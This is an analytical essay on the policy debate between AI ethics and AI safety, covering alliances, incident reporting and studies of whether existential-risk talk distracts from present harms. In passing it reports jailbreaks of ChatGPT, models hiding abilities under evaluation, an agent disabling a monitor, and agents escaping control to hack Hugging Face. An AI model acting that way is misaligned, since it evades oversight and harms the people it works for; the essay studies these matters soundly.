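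Governments also need people who can use these tools. In 2016 Baum thought they had little capacity to make good AI policy, partly because computer science had less of a tradition of engaging with policy than fields such as biotechnology, and partly because AI companies paid so well. Officials hired to deal with present harms would be in place when a more dangerous system arrived. Stix and Maas add that using old rules, though they often fit a new problem poorly, can be better than waiting years for new ones.

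### Votes, and three possible alliances

The argument from votes is that the two groups can pass together what neither can pass alone. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 28 care mainly about present harms and another 28 mainly about existential risk. Together they have 56 votes, so a combined bill can lose five of them and still pass, but it fails if six members dislike the other half of the bill enough to vote against it. The order of legislation also matters, because members who get their law on present harms first no longer need the other group's votes.

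Häggström points out a third group, the AI accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will slow AI down. Any two of the three groups could ally against the third, and he found that people had suggested or tried all three combinations.

In a public debate in June 2023 over whether AI poses an existential risk, Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI ethicist, argued on the same side against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The philosopher Émile Torres instead groups AI safety with accelerationism, because both grew out of the same futurist movements. Torres expects AI safety researchers who now want a slowdown to rejoin the race once they believe they can make AI safe. Häggström used to find this absurd, but he concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories say they are concerned about safety and race ahead anyway.

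He wants AI ethicists to ally with AI safety advocates, since both ask for caution and accelerationists oppose both. But alliances seem to depend on the question. AI ethicists may side with safety advocates on whether companies need rules and with accelerationists on whether extinction is a real danger. A campaigner could therefore gain votes for a bill from people who still tell the press that existential risk is science fiction.

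Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have hardly begun to combine their concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. They then checked by hand every paper the model had initially marked as doing either. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged, and only 59 papers both engaged closely with the other field and connected its concerns with their own. Outright rejection of the other field was also rare, at 1.48 percent of AI ethics papers and 0.34 percent of AI safety papers. Many of the disengaged papers are on technical subjects and had no particular reason to mention the other field, so the figures are better evidence of researchers' habits than of hostility. They are not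 evidence of how legislators would vote.

### A shared interest in AI that people can control

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users learned how to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, despite the company's safeguards. In a passage that Häggström quotes with approval, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI now and people who don't want AI to kill them in twenty years should get on the same side, because "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". He argued that neither group will get what it wants until that changes.

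This argument is attractive because an official can watch the failure happen without having to believe a forecast. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) uses recent failures this way, including a model's awareness that it was being evaluated, which could let it hide a dangerous ability during a test. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), developers admit that they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. This lack of control might also bring in allies from business. In August 2025, Semafor argued that AI had not yet taken over routine work because nobody could control it with anything close to certainty.

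But the failures are of different kinds. A chatbot that writes slurs for a persistent user is obeying the wrong person, whereas in Bostrom's treacherous turn a system hides goals of its own. A company might fix the first problem without fixing the second. OpenAI gave the reason in a 2023 statement quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*: its techniques relied on people supervising the AI, and people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Failure to control today's models is therefore a good reason to worry about stronger ones, but success would be a much weaker reason to relax. Campaigners who rely on present failures could lose their strongest evidence just as the larger danger grows.

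People in AI ethics also want more than control, because an employer whose hiring system follows instructions perfectly can instruct it to prefer men. Roytburg and Miller describe alignment, the task of making AI pursue the right goals, as a problem of control for AI safety and of justice for AI ethics, and they think each side needs the other's answer. Even so, Alexander's common ground covers harms that companies fail to prevent but not harms that they or their customers choose to cause.

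### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Charlotte Stix, then coordinator of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, thought the two communities could work together without settling any of this. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it describes judges who agree on a ruling without having to agree on the theory behind it. One judge may strike down a ban on a newspaper because democracy needs open debate, and another because people have a right to speak. Stix and Maas say that such agreements also made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

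Such an agreement is appropriate when people share an urgent practical problem but can't resolve their underlying disagreement soon, because they lack the evidence or the time to argue it through. Stix and Maas thought AI met both conditions, though they acknowledged that others might not find it so urgent.

One of their examples is regulation of systems that steer what people see and believe. Someone in AI ethics might want these systems to be transparent because companies use them to watch and manipulate customers. Someone worried about the distant future might fear that a government will use later versions to lock in its own values indefinitely. Both could support a rule that holds the operators accountable and give their real reasons in public, so Soares's objection to hiding one's main concern would not apply.

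Stix and Maas wanted the two communities to act quickly, while AI policy was still young and before definitions, public attitudes and commercial interests became fixed. If the communities spent that time quarrelling, policymakers might start to treat them as rival lobbies and stop listening to them as experts. Meanwhile, other groups could establish a different view of AI, such as seeing it as an arms race between countries. Stix and Maas supported this with the histories of nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence, where they thought division had reduced experts' influence and cooperation had increased it.

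They acknowledged that an agreement which skips the underlying dispute may collapse without warning when AI changes and the two sides' interests diverge. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which stops the argument without producing any policy. They advised sticking to concrete measures.

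### A worked example: incident reporting

Mandatory incident reporting is a concrete policy, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it and auditing as common ground between AI safety and AI ethics that few papers discuss. Of the 59 papers that bridged the two fields, 38 came from AI safety and 21 from AI ethics. Thirteen of the safety papers discussed public oversight of this kind, as did one of the ethics papers.

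A law could require companies to tell a regulator within days when one of their AI systems seriously harms someone, discriminates unlawfully or escapes its operator's control. The regulator would keep a register, look for patterns and be able to demand an explanation.

The register would give AI ethics researchers evidence that individual victims can't collect. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the software was biased, but reports from fifty employers might point to the same supplier. AI safety researchers would learn of incidents such as an agent switching off a monitoring tool, even when this did no damage. They would also gain officials who know how to read such reports, and a legal definition of losing control of an AI system. The two groups wouldn't have to agree on which entries mattered more.

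The law would still leave large gaps for existential risk. Reporting works best for failures that recur, because regulators can use what they learn from one crash to prevent the next, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. A system that was behaving well while it waited for more power would generate no reports, so an empty register might be falsely reassuring. If the law covered only products on sale, it would miss the most capable models while their developers were using them internally. A regulator who received a frightening report would have no power to stop the company from training a stronger model.

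Legislators could close some of these gaps by including near misses and internal use, which people working on AI ethics would have little reason to oppose. Their agreement with people concerned about existential risk would be weakest on a power to halt training. That power would matter most for existential risk, and companies would fight it hardest, but allies who think extinction is far-fetched would gain little from it.

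### Would anyone extend the tools?

A register built for biased software may never expand to cover existential risk. Its staff could be busy with consumer complaints, companies would resist new duties, and the allies who helped pass the law would already have what they wanted. Stix and Maas themselves warn that the early framing of an issue can be hard to change later, and an agency founded to deal with discrimination might regard loss of control as outside its remit.

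The usual reply is that without the register, campaigners would face the same companies and have to create the agency as well. Kingdon's American example, in which a traffic safety law led to a general workplace safety law within four years, shows that governments do sometimes extend a precedent to a neighbouring field. But those laws all dealt with injuries that were already happening. A safer course is to define "incident" in the first law to include loss of control. However, that would link present harms to existential risk in a single bill and let critics attack the whole bill through its least plausible part.

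A more serious difficulty is that there may be too little time. Most of these proposals were written before 2023 by people who thought they had decades. In 2015 Baum wrote that experts saw a significant probability of catastrophic AI "within this century or next", and in 2021 Stix and Maas cited researchers who expected human-level AI within five decades. Baum compared the norms he wanted among AI researchers to those against slavery and racism, which took generations to spread. If AI surpasses human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, a gradual change in professional norms will come too late.

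Supporters can answer that the case for an alliance still holds on shorter timelines. Häggström endorsed Alexander's appeal in 2024, when many forecasts had already fallen below ten years, and his only reservation was that twenty years now sounded too long. Legislators can trade votes within one session, and a failure of control can alarm people overnight. Short timelines also make existing agencies and reporting systems more valuable, because there may be no time to build new ones. This is a good argument for using whatever past work on present harms has produced, but a much weaker one for starting a new campaign on deepfakes in the hope that it leads to policy on superintelligence.

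Shorter forecasts also weaken Baum's original reason for relying on co-benefits, which was that people don't care about the distant future. Campaigners can appeal to listeners' self-interest if AI might kill them within a few years, as Häggström now recommends. Co-benefits would still be useful with officials who don't believe the forecasts.

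## The case that policy should rest on present and demonstrated harms

The critics whom ControlAI and Soares worry about hold that governments should act on harms people can already document, and that extinction does not yet warrant a central place in policy. They do not think they are derailing anything by saying so. Most of their arguments are about how attention to existential risk affects present harms, but an official convinced by them has a reason to keep existential risk off the agenda.

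Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute with Kate Crawford, makes the moral case. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that if governments wait for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", they imply that harm to everyone else doesn't matter yet.

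Outsiders can also measure a demonstrated harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial recognition systems had error rates up to 35 percent higher for darker-skinned women, as She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored* recounts. A regulator could order a company to fix such a fault and then repeat the test, which nobody can do with extinction.

### A risk without a track record

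Insurers can estimate the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from past strikes, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions from which to estimate the risk from AI. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make this point by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about that risk. They compare the alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit hits a hare on the head, the hare decides the world is ending, and its panic starts a stampede that nearly carries the other animals into the sea.

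AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) also objects to putting two kinds of probability in the same formula, because this makes a guess look like a measurement. Anyone can check the probability of a coin landing heads by tossing it many times, but researchers get the probability that human-level AI arrives by 2030 by asking experts for their opinions. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that at a New York hearing in October, former AI researchers warned of losing control, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk.

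This is a good objection to precise percentages but a weaker one to worrying about the risk, since a risk that nobody can quantify may be large.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google, recalls in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though the model now seems quaint. Her example shows that developers can raise false alarms, but a mistake about a weak model is poor evidence about a much stronger one.

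Whether talk of existential risk is a distraction depends on whether the risk is real, as Häggström points out. Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the money should go elsewhere, but if she is wrong, it is a mistake to silence the people warning about it. Häggström's own argument has three premises:

- Developers can build machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human brains by a crude search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design.
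- They could do so in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless developers take great care over its goals, such a machine may pursue something that conflicts with human welfare. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources.

He admits that nobody has proved the third premise, but he complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely say which premise is false. He adds that calling the risk science fiction doesn't help, because someone in 2017 would have said the same about GPT-4.

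Events in 2026 made it harder to call loss of control purely speculative. Over about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any humans. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes hundreds of agents exploiting Hugging Face's security gaps while pursuing a testing goal.

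Developers have therefore lost control of AI agents, at least briefly, and only the later steps, in which a system escapes for good and kills people, can still be called speculative. The hack did no known harm to ordinary people, and it fits Gebru's view of AI as faulty and unreliable at least as well as it fits Bostrom's treacherous turn. Someone in AI ethics could count it as a present harm, demand that OpenAI answer for it, and still find extinction far-fetched.

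### Limited attention and money

In its simplest form, the distraction argument is that a politician who hears ten warnings about AI will remember only a few. Extinction is likely to be one of them, and it may displace a warning about biased mortgage software. Nature's editorial of June 2023 applied this argument to public debate. Jecker and colleagues apply it to ethics, where they think headlines about extinction divert attention from bias, false information, lost creative work and threats to privacy.

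Loi and colleagues also worry that prioritizing alignment research leaves less money for immediate problems, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. They report that the funder Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. They blame longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, and the result outweighs any present harm. AlgorithmWatch accepts that future people matter and that near-term and long-term work could inform each other, but it thinks the two will remain at odds as long as "one framework is designed to override the other".

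That criticism applies to an argument that many campaigners no longer need. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The 1 percent is a guess, so the objection about false precision still applies. But someone who accepts the guess doesn't have to be a longtermist to think preventing extinction deserves a large budget.

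Jecker and colleagues also compare AI with other dangers that could become existential, including nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes and climate change. They assume that these are at least as likely as AI to do so, and conclude that halting AI while doing little about them would be inconsistent. A halt would also give up benefits, since AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics. However, they give no evidence for their assumption about likelihood, and a government could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

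They also cite a 2023 Nature poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58 percent said AI tools could entrench bias and 55 percent said they could make fraud easier. But that poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how those scientists would rank the risk of extinction.

Researchers can test whether attention is fixed, but none of this shows that it is. Häggström was surprised that the complaint was not mutual. Apart from an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky, he found little sign of AI safety researchers asking AI ethics to step back. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias, but added that people urgently needed to confront bias. Häggström accuses Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of cutting the point about urgency when they quoted Hinton.

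This is one man's reading of the literature, and he says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety. Money might also explain part of the pattern, because if AI safety receives outsized resources, as AlgorithmWatch believes, its researchers have less reason to complain about anyone else's share. Soares advises people who fear extinction not to lead with lesser issues, which is different from asking AI ethics researchers to stop talking.

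### Who profits from talk of extinction

Gebru's main charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, market unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

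She also thinks that talk of an autonomous superintelligence shifts blame to the machine from the people who design it, fund it and profit from it. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays under control, the company's profits are safe, and if it doesn't, no shareholders will be left to object. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, costs the company money now.

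These incentives are real, but some of them conflict. Big Technology argues that the warnings are terrible marketing, because politicians have responded with hearings and calls for pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth before selling shares to the public. Gebru, by contrast, sees the share sales as part of a rush for capital that she thinks makes companies forget about ethics and explains much of their behaviour, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*.

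The industry is also divided. Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, spoke against one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. Another co-founder, the investor Marc Andreessen, thinks fears of existential risk are overblown. These positions are hard to see as a single strategy, though a company could still issue warnings while lobbying against the rules that would affect it most.

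Even proof that the warnings were profitable wouldn't show that they were false, but it would justify seeking advice from people with no stake in the companies, as critics of the industry have long wanted.

### Who gets to decide

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists show "wide-eyed credulity" towards people from the industry, whether they promise utopia or predict doom, and treat critics as mere sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender tells the magazine that countering the companies' power will take many kinds of expertise. A nurse knows what happens when a hospital's software makes a bad recommendation, and a benefits claimant knows how hard it is to appeal against one. Neither can say much about superintelligence, so when that becomes the subject, the discussion is left to people who build AI or study its future.

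Jecker and colleagues object that longtermists claim to speak for all of humanity, but their best-known representatives are a narrow group from the technology industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many other traditions start from obligations to family and community. The paper mentions ubuntu, an African ethic that allows some partiality towards people alive now.

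Loi and colleagues point out that a policy to prevent extinction involves choices about who pays and which rights give way. Because everybody opposes extinction, the policy can seem politically neutral, which can hide those choices. As an example of how influence works in practice, they describe a 2022 Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but not that the fellow changed anything Heinrich did.

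Some of the same concern applies to the calls for a slowdown, which Hooker thinks are partly about letting a few large companies dictate the pace for everyone else. Gebru similarly argues in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* that when national security becomes the only way to discuss AI, governments can take decisions out of public debate.

Some of this criticism of AI safety is fair. Transformer describes a field built on the belief that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's input or permission. But many who fear extinction now want more public involvement. The 2025 statement against superintelligence would allow its development only with strong public support, and PauseAI holds public marches. AlgorithmWatch's charge that people treat AGI as inevitable fits the companies and the philosophers who plan for AGI's arrival better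 than it fits these campaigners, who are asking governments to forbid it.

### Catastrophic risk without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the May 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since developed an alternative with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In an autumn 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complain that people treat the warnings as either true or a cynical trick, and that few consider that the people giving them may be sincere but mistaken, and that they may be harming AI safety.

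Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments largely ignored such advice, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

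They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because its experts have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. When Amodei suggested that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet, they found this somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They also worry about slower damage, such as chatbots speeding the decline of journalism by drawing readers away from news sites. None of these dangers requires superintelligence, because AI amplifies weaknesses that societies already have.

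*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, recommends resilience, which means making societies better able to absorb damage whatever its cause. A hospital that can run for a week without the internet is safer from criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents. The paper also warns that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things worse if superintelligence never arrives.

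In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats valid to worry about and says he is glad that people research them. But he expects the effects of more capable models on the world to take decades, because he sees many bottlenecks along the way. Of Häggström's premises, he most clearly disputes the second, about timing.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. It also objects to labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. Much of the disagreement is about speed. Governments can strengthen hospitals and networks as problems appear if dangerous AI takes decades to arrive, but if it takes two years, they may not finish in time, and a superintelligence might get around whatever they had built.

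The Hugging Face hack gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about misplaced attention. It made few headlines, far fewer than one Anthropic researcher's resignation and prediction of extinction did soon afterwards, although the hack was a documented failure and better evidence that AI agents can escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to hacks being in the news every day, whereas extinction is visceral.

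Resilience spending appeals to people who want action on existential risk because even officials who think superintelligence is impossible can support it, and some of it would help against less extreme AI disasters. But those officials might then feel that the government had dealt with catastrophic AI, while companies kept trying to build AI that no hospital could withstand.

### Handling both risks at once

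Ordinary risk management offers a way to discuss these priorities without first agreeing on which danger is worse. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for climate policy that could make its business unworkable. Its managers can plan for both without calling either a distraction. They estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, then decide whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it (usually to an insurer) or stop the activity that causes it.

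For AI, a government might rate biased software as likely but less damaging, and runaway AI as unlikely but the most damaging. It could then spend money on both, in proportion to the danger and the chance of reducing it. Jecker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, favoring a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. AlgorithmWatch is also willing to borrow forecasting methods, provided that the calculations don't neglect justice and people's rights.

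The method can't supply the missing probability. If one adviser puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and another at one in a million, a chart will record their disagreement without resolving it. Some critics would refuse to fill in the chart at all, because they think even listing extinction concedes too much to the companies. And a government that did fill it in could accept that the risk was real but decide to tolerate it for now and do nothing more.

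## Whether attention to one AI risk takes attention from another

A government can plan for both present harms and existential risk only if attention to one leaves enough for the other. A scandal over biased software could draw attention away from existential risk or bring more attention to it. Climate researchers use the term "finite pool of worry" for a similar idea, that people who worry more about one risk worry less about others.

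Häggström describes AI safety and AI ethics as neighbouring parts of a larger field that covers all systematic thinking about AI's effects on society. Attention to one can benefit both if it convinces people that the larger field matters, but he thinks only evidence can show whether this happens. When he republished his essay as a book chapter in 2026, he attributed the perceived conflict between the two mostly to misunderstandings.

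His example concerns what AI safety does to AI ethics, but the model works just as well in the other direction.

### A smaller share of more attention

Existential risk gets a share of the total attention that people give to AI risk. A scandal about a present harm will probably raise the total and lower that share, so existential risk gains attention only if the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

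Suppose AI risk gets 100 units of attention in total, and 30 of them go to existential risk. A scandal about chatbots and children then brings more people into the debate, and existential risk's share falls from 30 to 22 percent. If total attention rises to 150 units, existential risk gets 33, a small gain. If the total rises only to 120, it gets 26.4, a loss. The break-even total is about 136. Attention to present harms rises from 70 units to 117 in the first case and to 93.6 in the second, so people who campaign on them might not notice if existential risk had lost attention.

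A fall in existential risk's share of attention is not enough to show that present harms have displaced it. If existential risk gets 30 of 100 units of attention and a scandal adds 40 units to present harms, its share falls from 30 to about 21 percent. Someone counting headlines might conclude that present harms had taken attention from existential risk, although it still gets 30 units.

Attention to an idea also doesn't mean acceptance of it. When Nature told its readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, it drew more attention to existential risk.

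### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest test of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were all about AI as a catastrophic risk for one group, present harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

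Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

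The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading nothing. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
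| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing one. In February, they also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, by about two-thirds as much. This spillover was smaller in June and not statistically significant. The only hint of displacement came in May, when people who read the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened. That result narrowly missed significance, and the June estimate had the opposite sign.

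Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, so they may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

The experiments can't show what months of news coverage would do, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore overstated the result when it concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

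### The missing comparison

These results are about how reading about existential risk affects concern about present harms. The same experiments could also test the reverse, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. A lower rating than the control group's would indicate the displacement that advocates of separation fear, while a higher one would indicate spillover.

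Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings for every group, but the text of their article gives no effect size or significance test for this comparison. People who cite the study as proof that concerns about AI don't compete are therefore relying on half of it. Hoes and Gilardi's data and code are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect size and test its significance without a new experiment.

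Later work has not filled the gap. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "Doomsday" group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The other four groups read texts that described AI systems in human terms to varying degrees, and no group read specifically about present harms.

An earlier and much smaller experiment did test both directions. Daniel Friedrich ran it in 2023 as a four-week project for a course on AI governance, and reported it in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. He surveyed 82 students about AI safety and AI bias, varying which they considered first. Those who began with AI safety gave more support to policies against AI bias, with a standardised effect of 0.23. Beginning with AI bias had no significant effect on concern about AI safety, and Friedrich found no sign that it made students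 think AI safety was a less serious problem or reduced their support for policy or research funding to address it.

This result matters most here, but it is weak evidence. If half the students answered in each order, there were about 40 in a group, and a study of that size can easily miss a moderate effect. Students who worried more about one kind of risk also tended to worry more about the other, but the correlation was only 0.28, so concern about one accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in concern about the other. Even that correlation could come from a general unease about technology, in which case raising someone's concern about bias would not affect their concern about extinction.

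### Testing a linked message

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a message that moved from present harms to existential risk. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then covered emerging problems, catastrophe (including AI threatening people on its own) and finally regulation.

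Engagious expected that starting with familiar concerns would make the less familiar ones more credible. In July this didn't work well enough. The script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these citations fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the August round, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the hack, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

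Nobody in the focus groups seems to have heard the warnings of catastrophe without the present harms, so the test can't show whether linking the two helped. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and people responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, conservatives had heard about jobs and children in July and remained unconvinced about catastrophe. The most obvious difference in August was an incident in which AI had escaped its developers' control. If that explains the change, spillover may depend on how closely a present harm resembles the larger danger, and a campaign about power bills would do less to persuade people of existential risk than one about runaway agents.

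The focus groups also provide a small test of whether one weak claim discredits a whole message. In July the script included the claim that AI is making people dumber, which fell flat because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. Engagious does not report that the weaker claim discredited the rest of the script. But the opposing script made promises about health, food and the economy, and Engagious does not mention testing the reply that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Someone who fears derailment would want that reply tested first.

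Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". This is good news for a campaigner who wants votes for a bill, but it also means that support for the bill is poor evidence that people accept existential risk.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which was the most compelling and which the least (*From catastrophic to concrete*). Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Because respondents chose between messages, one could do better only if another did worse. This method is useful for a campaigner who has room for a single message, but it can't show whether someone who finds a message about jobs compelling becomes more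 receptive to one about extinction.

Present harms have an advantage in competing for attention because they have victims. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, stories of AI harm raised readers' concern, and stories about an identifiable person raised it more than statistics did because readers found them more vivid. Extinction has not happened to anyone, so campaigners can't tell that kind of story about it. Stories about present harms may therefore both raise T and lower s.

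### Searches, followers and grants

Like Hoes and Gilardi, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, studied whether attention to existential risk takes attention from present harms. Existential risk had received a burst of attention in spring 2023, after GPT-4 and the two open letters. That December, he checked whether present harms had since lost out in policy, Google searches, Twitter followers or grants.

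Most of the policy evidence suggested that attention to existential risk had not displaced attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. However, Grunewald counted the Bletchley Park summit as some evidence of displacement, because more of its sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk than with democracy and fairness.

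For Google searches he used a simple causal model and data from January 2022 onwards. It assumes that interest in, say, the Algorithmic Justice League, a group founded by Joy Buolamwini, depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally and other factors that nobody observed. It also assumes that the unobserved factors behind each variable are independent of one another. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk then went with:

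- a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.49);
- a rise of 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender (0.20 to 0.59);
- a fall of 0.3 for copyright (−0.44 to −0.10);
- a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics" (−0.24 to −0.02).

The estimates showed no general pattern. They were positive for two topics and negative for two, and the interval included zero for the other ten. Searches for the two topics with negative estimates still increased after the burst, so any displacement was smaller than the effect of whatever else was drawing people to them.

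Grunewald says the model is not accurate, because it probably leaves out other common causes. For instance, a scandal at OpenAI could lead people to look up both extinction and Emily Bender. The model also assumes a direction of influence. In an ordinary linear regression, swapping cause and effect leaves the sign of each coefficient unchanged, so the positive coefficient for the Algorithmic Justice League is equally consistent with interest in present harms raising interest in existential risk. The negative coefficient for copyright is consistent with interest in either topic reducing interest in the other.

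Critics of AI did not lose followers or funding either. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender all gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or soon after the burst. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald warned that foundations take months to decide on grants, so a loss of interest might not have shown up yet.

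Grunewald's search data also bear on whether present harms draw attention away from existential risk. After the spring of 2023, interest in existential risk fell back while interest in several present harms kept rising. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would a news story getting old, and Grunewald attributed the decline to interest in existential risk returning to its normal level.

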